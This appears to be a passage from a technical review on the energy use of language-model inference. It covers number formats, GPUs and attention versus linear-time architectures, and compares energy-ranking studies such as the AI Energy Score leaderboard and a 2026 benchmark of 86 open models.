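Under the roofline rule, FP8 should have its greatest advantage in small batches, because weights make up most of the data the chip reads for each token there, and FP8 halves them. Chung and colleagues attribute its loss in small batches to the extra work the software does to convert values to FP8 and back and to rescale them. These steps do little arithmetic per byte, and they take up a larger share of the time in a small batch. The chip also has more FP8 capacity than a small batch can use, so more of it sits idle while still drawing static power.

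This explanation is plausible, but the study does not time the conversion steps separately, so the evidence for them is indirect. If the explanation is right, the crossing point depends on the software as much as on the chip, and a later version of vLLM could move it. Software also had a large effect on the results for Qwen 3 Coder 480B. Its FP8 version used more time and energy at every batch size because vLLM at the time could not split that version's attention work evenly between GPUs. Some chips drew static power while they waited for the slowest one.

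Niu and colleagues found that FP8 cut the energy per token of Llama 3 405B by roughly 30 per cent. They tested batches of 128 and 256, in the range where the Michigan group also found savings, so they could not have seen the reversal.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model therefore has two parameter counts, the total and the smaller number active for any one token. Qwen 3 30B A3B has about 30.5 billion total parameters and 3.35 billion active parameters.

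Neither the model's total parameter count nor its active parameter count predicts its energy use. It used 3.56 times less energy per token than Qwen 3 32B, an ordinary ("dense") model with nearly the same total. But Qwen 3 32B has almost ten times as many active parameters, so a forecast based on active parameters would have overestimated the saving nearly threefold.

The two models differ in cache size as well as in their experts. *Memory Inception* calculates that the 30B model's cache takes 96 KiB per token, and vLLM reports the same figure. This is just over a third of what the 32B model needs. Part of the measured saving may therefore come from the smaller cache rather than the experts, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

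Qwen 3 235B A22B used more energy per token than the dense 32B model, although it has only 22 billion active parameters. All 235 billion parameters still have to be in memory. In BF16 they take up about 470 GB, more than two B200s can hold, and the GPUs have to exchange data at every step. The model still used far less energy per token than a dense model with 235 billion parameters would. The three hidden quantities explain the direction of each of these results but not the size, and Chung and colleagues offer no formula that would have predicted 3.56.

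### H100 against B200 at equal latency

For each chip, Chung and colleagues chose the configuration that used the least energy while keeping the median time between tokens within a set limit. Comparing chips at the same batch size would have favoured whichever chip that size suited. They repeated the selection at limits of 50, 100 and 250 milliseconds, so the same model can appear up to three times in the totals.

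The B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35 per cent. The largest saving was 82 per cent, for Qwen 3 235B on problem solving. Such a large model needs many H100s and leaves little of their memory for caches, whereas fewer B200s can hold it.

A few exceptions occurred at tight limits. At 50 milliseconds, Qwen 3 30B A3B used less energy on two H100s with a batch of 128 than on one B200 with a batch of 64. For a version of Qwen 3 235B in FP8, eight H100s with a batch of 192 used 33 per cent less energy than two B200s with a batch of 64.

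The ranking changes because the 50-millisecond limit on each step restricts the batch size before memory does. A larger batch makes the step longer. Splitting the work between two H100s shortens the step, which leaves time for twice as many requests, and this gain outweighs the communication overhead. At 100 or 250 milliseconds, the B200 also has time for a large batch, and it avoids most of the communication.

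In the first exception, the two H100s used less energy than the B200, but how much less is uncertain. Chung and colleagues write that they used 53 per cent less, which would mean that the B200 used more than twice as much. However, their summary of all 72 comparisons gives the B200's worst result as 53 per cent more than the H100, which would make the H100s' saving about 35 per cent.

These comparisons hold the limit constant, but not the number of chips. An operator who chooses two H100s over one B200 to save energy also has to buy, house and cool a second GPU, and a GPU's energy reading includes none of that. The limit also doesn't cover the time to the first token.

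The result was less decisive for an earlier pair of chips, the A100 and H100. In the 2025 benchmark, the Pareto frontier of time and energy for Llama 3.1 8B included configurations on both. Decode is memory-bound, so the H100's extra arithmetic capacity helped little. An operator who could accept up to 100 milliseconds per token could use 44 per cent less energy than the fastest configuration. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is compute-bound, all the configurations on the frontier used the H100.

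The B200's advantage over the H100 was also smaller for image and video generation, with median savings of 15 per cent for images and 4 per cent for video. The video saving is smaller than the scale error of about 5 per cent that the Oxford group found in the sensors of earlier Nvidia cards, so it may not be real.

### When the GPU is waiting for something else

Prompts with images took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text-only prompts, and prompts with video took 1.3 to 15 times as much. One reason is that the host computer's processor, rather than the GPU, has to convert images and video frames into a form the model can read. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, the processor could not do this fast enough, so the batch stayed small even though the GPU had unused memory.

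The group's account handles this case well, since the unused cache space rules out memory as the limit and points to the idle GPU. But the energy figures are least complete here, because the measurement boundary excludes the processor, which is doing much of the work. A faster GPU would only wait longer for the processor, so a ranking of GPUs on this task would partly reflect the speed of the processors paired with them.

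### What two Nvidia chips cannot show

The B200 differs from the H100 in memory capacity, memory speed and arithmetic speed, so when it uses less energy, the study can suggest which difference was responsible but cannot isolate it. The H200 improves on the H100 only in memory, so testing it as well would have shown how much of the 35 per cent saving came from memory alone.

Both chips also run the same software and report their energy through the same maker's sensors. The argument about memory and batch size should hold for any accelerator that keeps weights and caches in external memory, including Google's and AMD's. But the study gives no evidence on where the curves for those other chips end, at what batch size FP8 starts to save energy on them, or which chip would use the least energy at 50 milliseconds. Extending the method to other hardware is harder than running the same program there.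 *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* notes that some hardware offers no way to read its energy use from software, and readings from different makers may cover different components.

The results also come from one version of the software, vLLM 0.11.1 for the language models. Two weeks after the study, The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) introduced an analysis of how a year of software updates had reduced energy use for the same models on the same hardware. Anyone who compared a 2026 result for one chip with a 2025 result for another would mistake those software improvements for a difference between the chips.

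Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they also left each GPU's power limit unchanged. *The Joule Point* found that as the limit falls, energy per inference first drops, then rises once the longer running time uses more energy than the lower power saves. The limit that minimises energy differs between cards and workloads. The "minimum-energy" configurations in the Michigan study are therefore minimums only among the settings the group tried. Lowering the limit can save about 30 per cent of the energy on large GPUs, nearly as much as the median gap between the H100 and the B200.

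The University of Michigan group can measure only models whose weights are public. Its *AI energy use* states that the group's software cannot evaluate queries to proprietary models in private data centres, so outsiders have to rely on estimates or on what the companies publish about those models.

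## Attention against linear-time models as inputs grow longer

Long answers used more energy per token in the Michigan tests because standard attention requires the chip to read a growing cache for each new token. Researchers have spent years on replacements whose work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but they have struggled to establish the length at which a replacement becomes faster. That length depends on the chip, the software and how much effort the testers put into each method.

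### Two growth rates and where they cross

Most language models are Transformers, which rely on attention. For a text of *n* tokens, attention makes about *n²*/2 comparisons in total, whether the chip does them together in prefill or token by token in decode.

Linear attention keeps a running summary instead. The model computes a key and a value for each token as usual, but it does not store them. It adds their product to a table of fixed size, the state:

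*new state = old state + key × value*

To look something up, the model multiplies the state by the current token's query, the list of numbers that standard attention would compare with every earlier key. The work per token and the memory use stay constant however long the text is. But the state is a small table shared by thousands of tokens, so their entries interfere with one another. State-space models also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. The best known is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), in which each token influences how much of the old state the model keeps.

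Suppose attention takes *a·n²* milliseconds on some machine and a linear design takes *b·n*. They tie when

*a·n² = b·n, which gives n = b/a*

Attention is faster on texts shorter than this length, and the linear design is faster on longer ones. If a programmer rewrites the attention kernel (the program that performs one operation on the accelerator) to run in half the time, *a* halves and the crossover length doubles.

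### Long Range Arena

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of more efficient versions of attention, but nearly every paper tested its own version on different tasks. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) tested ten of them on the same six tasks, with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The tasks included evaluating nested lists of operations, judging whether one paper cites another, and deciding whether a dashed line connects two points in an image.

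They also measured speed and peak memory on Google's TPU v3 chips, with batches of 32. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy averaged over five tasks because every model failed the sixth and longest.

| Model | Steps per second, 1K tokens | Steps per second, 4K tokens | Peak memory, 1K (GB) | Peak memory, 4K (GB) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 8.1 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 9.48 | 54.4 |
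| Performer | 9.5 | 8.0 | 0.37 | 1.06 | 51.4 |
| Linear Transformer | 9.1 | 7.8 | 0.37 | 1.03 | 50.6 |
| BigBird | 7.4 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 2.88 | 55.0 |
| Reformer | 4.4 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 2.28 | 50.7 |

Performer, a form of linear attention, was 5.7 times as fast as the standard Transformer at 4,000 tokens but only 1.2 times as fast at 1,000. Its time per step rose by just 19 per cent when the input quadrupled, so most of that time must have been independent of input length, and these inputs are too short to show how Performer's time grows. Reformer was slower than the standard Transformer at every length. BigBird was the only one of the ten alternatives to exceed the Transformer's average accuracy, and it was hardly any faster.

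All the models used the same settings, including the number of layers, and none was tuned separately. Tay and colleagues warned that tuning could change the models' ranking and called a perfectly fair evaluation "almost impossible".

### FlashAttention

The standard software of the time computed a score for every pair of tokens, wrote the whole *n*-by-*n* table to the GPU's external memory, and read it back for the softmax, which turns each row of scores into fractions that add up to one.

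*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes attention without writing the table of attention scores to external memory. Its kernel processes the tokens in blocks small enough for the GPU's on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast as external memory on Nvidia's A100. Each fraction in a softmax depends on its row's total, so the kernel keeps a running total for each row and rescales the partial result after every block. Training needs the scores a second time, so the kernel recomputes them. The output is the same as standard attention's.

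For the language model GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 tokens on an A100, one training pass through attention gave these figures:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOPs) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| External memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13 per cent more arithmetic than standard attention in less than a fifth of the time. Standard attention was memory-bound, so its running time depended mainly on memory traffic. Dao and colleagues say this is why many versions of attention that cut FLOPs to linear or nearly linear growth ran no faster than the standard one.

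FlashAttention is still quadratic, and only *a* changed. The group also timed several rivals on an A100, which makes it possible to calculate how far the crossing points moved. A training pass over 4,096 tokens took 124.2 ms with the attention kernel in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 37.5 ms with FlashAttention and 116.3 ms with Reformer. If attention grows with the square of the length and Reformer in proportion to it, Reformer ties with PyTorch's attention at

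*4,096 × 116.3 ÷ 124.2 ≈ 3,800 tokens*

and with FlashAttention at about 12,700. The table compares such estimates with the pair of tested lengths between which the measured times crossed.

| Rival | Tie with PyTorch, estimated | Measured | Tie with FlashAttention, estimated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linformer | 270 | 256–512 | 880 | 512–1,024 |
| Local attention | 1,400 | 256–512 | 4,600 | 4,096–8,192 |
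| Reformer | 3,800 | 2,048–4,096 | 12,700 | Above 8,192 |

Reformer ran out of memory before it could catch up with FlashAttention. The estimate comparing local attention with PyTorch is too high because local attention's running time is not proportional to length on short inputs.

These crossing points favour attention, because Dao and colleagues compared a kernel they had optimised by hand with reference versions of the rival methods. They also optimised one approximate method by hand, block-sparse FlashAttention, which computes only a fixed selection of blocks in the table. It overtook the exact version between 256 and 512 tokens and was nine times as fast at 4,096 tokens.

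The value of *a* also changes between GPUs. FlashAttention was 2 to 4 times as fast as PyTorch's kernel on the A100. It was 2.5 to 4.5 times as fast on the RTX 3090, where avoiding external memory saves more time because that memory is slower. The gain was smaller on the T4, which has less on-chip memory. Dao and colleagues note that such kernels may not carry over from one GPU architecture to another.

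The FlashAttention paper repeated the Long Range Arena tasks on Nvidia GPUs. With FlashAttention, the ordinary Transformer trained 2.4 times as fast as without it, about level with Linformer (2.5) and linear attention (2.3) and ahead of Performer (1.8). Careful tuning raised the Transformer's score on the citation task from 57 to 82 per cent. Linear attention had trailed the Transformer by almost four points on average in 2020, but after tuning it was 0.3 points ahead.

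Reformer was slower than the standard Transformer on Google's TPUs but 1.3 times as fast on Nvidia's GPUs. The two studies also used different software and different mixes of input lengths, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the hardware.

### Parameters, FLOPs and the hardware lottery

*The Efficiency Misnomer*, a paper by Dehghani and other Google researchers at the ICLR conference in 2022, argues that parameter count, FLOPs and speed can rank the same models differently, so reporting only one may mislead. A Universal Transformer looks efficient by parameter count because it reuses the same layer, but it does as much arithmetic as a deep model. A Switch Transformer, which is a mixture-of-experts model, has many parameters but looks efficient by FLOPs. Ranking models by speed can produce yet another order.

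Measured speed has its own bias, according to Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which argues that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its day, even if it is not the best idea. Her main example is deep neural networks. The method for training them was well known by the 1980s, but they took off only around 2012, when researchers ran them on GPUs, originally developed for video games. Attention consists largely of multiplying big matrices, the operation that GPUs and TPUs do best. Because attention is popular, engineers also write better kernels for it, which lowers *a* and makes attention harder to displace. Designs with unusual operations can do badly on more specialised chips. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) notes that the host computer may have to take over any operation such a chip does not support.

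Measurements on existing chips are useful to an operator choosing a model this year, who gains nothing from an advantage that would appear only on hardware nobody makes. They are less useful to a researcher deciding which design to develop further, because a poor result may come from a kernel that someone could rewrite in a few months.

One way to separate the two is to report how close each kernel comes to the chip's limits. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) tested a method that reads only 30 per cent of the KV cache, timing it against full attention with three attention kernels on an A100 with 128,000 tokens of text.

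| Attention kernel | Share of peak memory bandwidth used by full attention | Speed-up from reading 30% of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 5% | 6.92× |
| Fused | 12% | 2.82× |
| Split-K | 78% | 1.29× |

By reducing memory traffic, the method can make decoding at most 1.6 times as fast. Any gain above that comes from inefficiency in the baseline. A paper that used the first kernel could accurately report a sevenfold speed-up, but a reader with a well-tuned system would get a 29 per cent speed-up.

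### Hybrid models

Researchers kept looking for linear designs after FlashAttention because it does little to speed up decode. It saves time by not writing the table of attention scores to memory, but in decode the chip still has to fetch the whole key-value cache for every token. This limitation matters more now that models write long chains of reasoning.

Purely linear models have trouble retrieving exact details from long texts. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models to write a string backwards, look up values by their keys and track 64 separate stacks of items. Mamba 2 failed all three tests. Most developers therefore build hybrids, in which a minority of layers keep full attention.

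*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained 72 models to compare different ratios of linear to full-attention layers. Scores on ordinary language modelling hardly changed with the share of full-attention layers, but recall improved as that share grew, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one. A test of general language ability alone would therefore miss the weaker recall of mostly linear models.

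With three linear layers for every full one, the time spent on attention is roughly

*¾·b·n + ¼·a·n²*

This equals *a·n²* at *n = b/a*, so a hybrid overtakes full attention at the same length as a purely linear model would. But its running time still grows quadratically, and it can never be more than four times as fast as full attention, however long the text is. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that in the hybrid Qwen3.5-4B, the few remaining full-attention layers take up most of the decode time when the context is long.

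### Kimi Linear against full attention

Kimi Linear is a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Its linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). For each new token, KDA looks up the value already stored in its state for that token's key and adds only the difference from the new value. Each row of the state also has its own forgetting rate. Zhang and colleagues trained the hybrid and two other models of the same size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, with compressed keys and values, and the other was a hybrid with an older linear method, Gated DeltaNet.

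Zhang and colleagues give formulas for the arithmetic that attention needs. With their settings, one KDA head takes about 127,000 FLOPs per token, while a head of full attention takes 256 FLOPs per token for each token in the text. The two counts tie at

*126,976 ÷ 256 ≈ 500 tokens*

Measured prefill times separated at much longer inputs than the formulas predict. The two designs were about equally fast at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and Kimi Linear was clearly faster from 128,000. It was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. The gap appeared later than predicted partly because the formulas cover only attention, and on short texts most of a model's time goes on other work. Full attention also probably ran closer to the chip's peak speed.

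At a million tokens, Kimi Linear decoded 2.2 times as fast as full attention with one request at a time, and 6.3 times as fast with larger batches (1.84 ms per token against 11.48 ms). The second figure is above the fourfold limit because the hybrid's smaller cache leaves room for more requests at once. The report's abstract gives it as "up to 6 times", but a later section describes the gain as theoretical. The report does not name the chip used for any of these timings.

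Kimi Linear was also more accurate on average than full attention. It scored 51.0 per cent against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. On eight tests with texts of about 128,000 tokens, it averaged 54.5 against 52.2, though full attention scored higher on three of them.

In a separate experiment on training efficiency, Zhang and colleagues carefully tuned the full-attention models at five sizes, then gave the hybrid the same settings. The hybrid needed about 14 per cent less computation to reach the same result, so a badly trained baseline does not explain its lead there. However, the group had already run several experiments to choose the hybrid's mix of layers and other details. The speed comparison is harder to judge because they do not state how close the full-attention kernel came to the chip's limits.

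### Later hybrids on short texts, memory and software

Hybrids can be slower on short texts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of the language model Mellum2 tried Gated DeltaNet hybrids, which were very attractive for long texts in large batches but lagged on short ones. One reason is that the chip has to process the entire state for every token, even at the start of a text. In Kimi Linear, the state of one head is a table of 128 by 128 numbers, as large as the keys and values of 64 tokens in an ordinary attention head. The developers also found that inference software had much less optimised kernels for the new layers. They expect the gap to shrink as the software matures, but some of it may remain because the chip would still have to process the entire state.

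The memory saving is easier to predict. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares the caches of three designs, each with about 7.4 billion parameters, for a text of 256,000 tokens.

| Design | Layers with a full cache | Cache (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32 | 32.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 7 | 7.0 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 5 | 5.0 |

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, here the last 128. GPT OSS 120B, one of the models in the Michigan tests, is also a hybrid, which probably helps explain its small cache. All three figures are the number of full-attention layers multiplied by one GiB, so they would be the same on any chip. Peak memory is higher because it also includes the weights and working space.

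Recent studies often compare linear methods with each other. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model with 80 billion parameters, reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA improved mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points in smaller trial models. The full-size model uses KDA, again with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. This result independently supports KDA's quality but gives no new evidence on how its speed compares with full attention's.

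Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. Its size gave programmers a strong reason to optimise KDA. Moonshot published its own kernels, and two inference software teams reported similar decode speeds for a single user. LMSYS (2026) reached about 113 tokens per second, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports 118 on 16 Nvidia GPUs. With speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, the speeds rose to 423 and 370 respectively. None of these figures compares K3 with a full-attention model of the same size, which would be extremely expensive to train.

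vLLM's engineers also had to redesign prefix caching for K3, and the change now helps other hybrids too. Prefix caching lets a server process the text at the start of many requests once and reuse the result. With ordinary attention, the software keeps the cache entries for the shared text. A linear-time model's state mixes all earlier tokens together, so the software has to save a copy of the state at the point where the requests diverge. A count of FLOPs per token would not include this overhead.

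### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison has to cover input lengths on both sides of the crossing point. The models should reach equal quality on tests that include recall, since other scores may not reveal what a linear design loses. Testers should put similar effort into each model's training settings and kernels, measure peak memory, and report how much of the chip's peak bandwidth each kernel uses. They should publish both operation counts and running times, because a large gap between the two may mean that better software could change the ranking.

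| | Long Range Arena | FlashAttention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths timed (tokens) | 1K–4K | 128–64K | 4K–1M |
| Quality | Standard Transformer beat nine of ten rivals | Mostly similar after tuning | Hybrid ahead on average |
| Effort on each side | Same settings for all, no tuning | Hand-written attention kernel against reference rivals | Careful training baseline, kernels hard to judge |
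| Memory | Peak, measured | Peak, measured | Cache only |
| Counts and times | Times only | Both | Both |
| Chips | Google TPU v3 | Nvidia A100 | Not named |

None of the three studies timed the same designs on chips from two makers. vLLM has run K3 on both Nvidia and AMD accelerators since the day the model was released, so the software for such a test now exists. The test would also need a full-attention model of similar size and quality, with an equally good kernel on each maker's chips.

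## Ranking language models by the energy they use

People choosing a language model can look up its scores on dozens of public tests, but rarely its energy use. Two projects have measured this for large numbers of models, under very different conditions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, runs the AI Energy Score with several partners. The project tests every model on the same type of GPU, one request at a time. In their October 2026 study, Yang and Armour kept the machines fully loaded with requests and also graded the answers.

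### One GPU and one request at a time

The AI Energy Score project began in February 2025. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) describes its leaderboard, which rates 166 models across ten kinds of task from one to five stars, like the energy labels on household appliances.

For each task, the team draws 1,000 examples in equal parts from three public datasets. The text-generation examples contain 369,139 input tokens, about 370 per request. The model answers them one by one on an Nvidia H100, or on several if it does not fit on one. The team runs the set ten times and reports the average GPU energy in watt-hours (Wh) per 1,000 requests. It also records processor and main-memory energy but leaves them out of the rating. According to the AI Energy Score documentation, the team fixed the GPU and batch size, which both affect energy use, so that any difference between two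 scores would come from the models. Anyone can run the same test on other hardware, but the results do not go on the official leaderboard.

A model's star rating depends on the other models in the list. The team divides the range between the lowest and highest energy for a task into five equal bands, and every model in the lowest band gets five stars. A single model with very high energy use can therefore improve the other models' ratings. On the task of finding an answer in a passage, t5-11b used 178 Wh per 1,000 requests, and 15 of the 18 models have five stars. One of the 15, t5-base, used 34 Wh, more than 500 times as much as the model that used the least.

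According to its documentation, the AI Energy Score leaderboard recalculates all its star ratings at each update, but the ratings in the latest version, from December 2025, are inconsistent with this. Among small text models, phi-4 used 28.7 Wh and has one star, while gemma-3-4b used 34.4 Wh and has four. The ratings match two separate scales, one for models tested in February 2025 and another for those tested in December, when a model that used 81.8 Wh widened the energy range for each star. Watt-hours are therefore a safer basis than stars for comparing models.

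Large models are harder to compare with smaller ones, even in watt-hours. Yi-1.5-34B used 56 Wh per 1,000 text-generation requests, while Llama 2 70B used 1,649 Wh, 29 times as much with about twice the parameters. Doubling the weights should roughly double the memory traffic, so most of the gap probably comes from spreading the work over several GPUs, or from the software that does so. The team rates models in three size classes, so the star ratings do not compare these two directly, but the leaderboard does not show how many GPUs each model used.

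### The reasoning results of December 2025

The December update included reasoning models. Fortune (2025) reported the main finding from 40 open models, that those using reasoning consumed on average 30 times more energy than those that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. The ratio varies greatly between models, as the leaderboard's figures for four small ones show.

| Model | Text generation (Wh per 1,000 requests) | Reasoning (Wh per 1,000 requests) | Ratio |
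|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.8 | 547 | 46 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 4.2 | 1,479 | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 18.4 | 9,462 | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 18.4 | 12,791 | 697 |

On the same reasoning task, by contrast, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next-80B used only 4 per cent more energy than the ordinary version (277 Wh compared with 267 Wh).

Very short answers in the text-generation test probably explain the largest ratios. In one test run, whose log is on Hugging Face, the model was set to write exactly ten tokens per request. That run used an A100, so the team may have changed the setting before it produced the leaderboard, but the published figures also point to short answers. Llama 3.1 8B used 17.4 Wh per 1,000 requests, or 63 joules each. For each token, the H100 has to read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds. Even if the chip drew only 200 watts,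 far below its 700-watt limit, 63 joules would run it for 0.31 seconds, long enough for at most 65 tokens. If the replies were this short, ratios in the hundreds are a poor guide to how much more energy a model uses when reasoning is switched on for an ordinary question.

Some of the reasoning answers look too short as well. Qwen3-235B used 301 Wh per 1,000 reasoning requests, or about 1,080 joules each, which is less than a fortieth of what the much smaller SmolLM3-3B used. Yang and Armour measured at least 9.8 joules per token when they sent single requests to large models on eight H100s. At that rate, 1,080 joules would produce about 110 tokens, but reasoning answers usually have thousands. The leaderboard does not show how many tokens each model wrote, so a reader cannot tell an efficient model from one that stopped early.

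### Full machines and marked answers

Yang and Armour tested 86 open-weight models from 11 families, with between 0.8 billion and 400 billion parameters. Half are mixture-of-experts models. Many recent models let the user switch thinking on or off, which changes both the quality and the length of the answers, so Yang and Armour counted each mode as a separate serving configuration, for a total of 134.

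The models were sorted by size into three groups. The small models ran on an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB of memory. The middle group ran on an RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB and on three other Nvidia machines. The large models ran on a server with eight H100s. Each model answered the questions in seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Questions | Attempts | Output cap (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
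| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 | 1 | 8K |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 1,000 | 1 | 16K |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 2 | 32K |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 | 1 | 16K |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | Competition mathematics | 60 | 4 | 32K |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 175 | 1 | 32K |
| BFCL | Using software tools | 2,073 | 1 | 4K per turn |

The output cap is the most that a model may write in one response, including its reasoning. If the model reaches the cap before giving an answer, Yang and Armour mark the question wrong but still count the energy used.

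The client program keeps 1.5 times as many requests open as the server will accept, so there is always a queue. vLLM decides how many to run together. The limit is 256 requests on three of the machines and up to 1,024 on the others. Like the Michigan group, Yang and Armour leave out the periods when the batch is filling or emptying by discarding the first 10 per cent and the last 15 per cent of the running time. They read the GPUs' own sensors throughout, so each card's scale error remains in the results.

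Each configuration has two summary figures, the ordinary average of its seven scores and the geometric mean of its seven energy figures, which is the seventh root of their product. In a plain sum, the programming benchmark would typically contribute 25 to 29 per cent of the energy and IFEval only 3 to 5 per cent, whereas the geometric mean gives every benchmark a similar weight. Both methods rank the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.985 between the rankings.

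### Equal scores at very different energy

For the main comparison, Yang and Armour used one number format in each group, which left 82 configurations. Of these, 21 lie on the Pareto frontier of score against energy for their group. The researchers compared each of the other 61 with the configuration that used the least energy while scoring at least as well. The median configuration off the frontier used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the one it was compared with, depending on the group.

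The largest gap was 27-fold, between IBM's Granite-4.2-30b with thinking on, which scored 77.6 points and used 1,307 Wh, and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B with thinking off, which scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. Both ran on the same card and have similar numbers of parameters, but Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and it wrote no long reasoning.

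Most of the frontier holds up when the questions and energy figures are varied. Yang and Armour redrew the benchmark questions 2,000 times and added random noise of 7 per cent to each energy figure, and 18 of the 21 configurations on the frontier stayed there in at least 85 per cent of the draws. The choice of benchmarks matters a little more, since only 16 of the 21 stayed on the frontier whichever benchmark was left out.

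Among configurations without thinking, scores rose by 22 to 29 per cent with each later year of release, but energy per point showed no detectable trend. The sample has few models from before mid-2025, so a slow improvement in energy per point could have gone undetected.

FP8 versions of the models used 27 per cent less energy on average than BF16 versions, and the median change in score was −0.15 points. FP8 used less energy in 27 of 28 pairs. The Michigan group found that FP8 used more energy in small batches, which is consistent with this result because Yang and Armour's servers ran large batches. A test with one request at a time might well have found that FP8 used more energy.

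### What thinking mode adds

Yang and Armour's data include 44 pairs in which the same model ran on the same machine with thinking off and on. Turning thinking on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, though the score fell in eight pairs.

The gain from thinking depended mostly on the model family. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai gained 12. The median Qwen model lost 0.7 points, and all eight pairs in which thinking lowered the score were Qwen models. Models that already did well without thinking gained less from it. In each of the three groups, a thinking configuration scored highest, but one without thinking came within five points and used a quarter to a sixth of the energy.

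The 3.7-fold increase is far below the AI Energy Score's 30-fold average and the 23-fold gap that the Michigan group measured for Qwen 3 32B. Much of the difference comes from what each study compared. Yang and Armour asked the same questions in both modes, and a model without thinking still writes out a solution to a mathematics problem. The Michigan group compared science answers with chat replies, while the AI Energy Score probably compared long reasoning with replies of a few tokens. Yang and Armour's output caps also lower their figure, because turning thinking on raised the share of requests that hit the cap from 3 to 17 per cent. A ratio for the energy used by reasoning should therefore be reported with the question, the length of the ordinary answer and the output cap.

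### Tokens and parameters as proxies

Many comparisons use token counts in place of energy because tokens are easy to count and providers charge by the token. But token counts leave out differences in energy per token. In Yang and Armour's tests, the number of tokens differed by a factor of 6 to 14 between the 10th and 90th percentile of configurations, and the energy per token differed by a factor of 3 to 10. Token count and energy per token were almost uncorrelated.

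Ranking the configurations by token count instead of energy put 18 to 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Random ordering would get half of them wrong, so token count is informative, but much of that information only separates thinking from non-thinking configurations. On the RTX 5090, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated nearly the same number of tokens without thinking, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Ranking by tokens also changes which models look best. Across all number formats, only 10 of the 25 configurations on the frontiers of score against energy are also on the frontiers of score against tokens.

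Active parameters had a weaker rank correlation with energy (0.28 to 0.52) than tokens did (0.70 to 0.79). Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, found that model size was also a weak predictor of accuracy and speed. Compressed versions of Phi 2 and Llama 3.2 3B take up about the same space, but Llama was more accurate and faster.

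Running time can be a better proxy for energy on a single device. Chakrabarti and colleagues sent requests one at a time in their benchmark, HoliBench, and found that energy rose in proportion to response time on each of four devices, because each device drew roughly the same power whatever model it ran. A tester who has measured that power once can multiply it by response time to estimate energy. The measurement applies only to that device and probably only to that load, since the server with eight H100s drew a third less power when Yang and Armour switched it from full load to single requests.

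### The output cap is part of the result

Hard problems use more energy mainly because reasoning models write more before they answer. Tests have to limit how much a model can write, and the limit affects both its score and its energy use. Suppose a model can solve 80 per cent of a set of problems but needs 60,000 tokens for each. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it scores zero and still uses the energy of 32,000 tokens per question. Raising the limit to 128,000 increases the score to 80 per cent and at least roughly doubles the energy used.

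Yang and Armour tested the effect of the token cap by running four thinking configurations with caps from 8K to 128K tokens. Raising the cap above the main study's 32K added 7 to 25 points on AIME 2026 and 6 to 21 on LiveCodeBench, and took 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 7 points means about two more problems solved.

The order of the models also changed with the cap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of the four on AIME 2026 with the 32K cap and first with the 128K cap. A buyer who saw only the 32K result would have rejected the most capable model of the four, but the 128K result alone does not show how much the model has to write to do that well.

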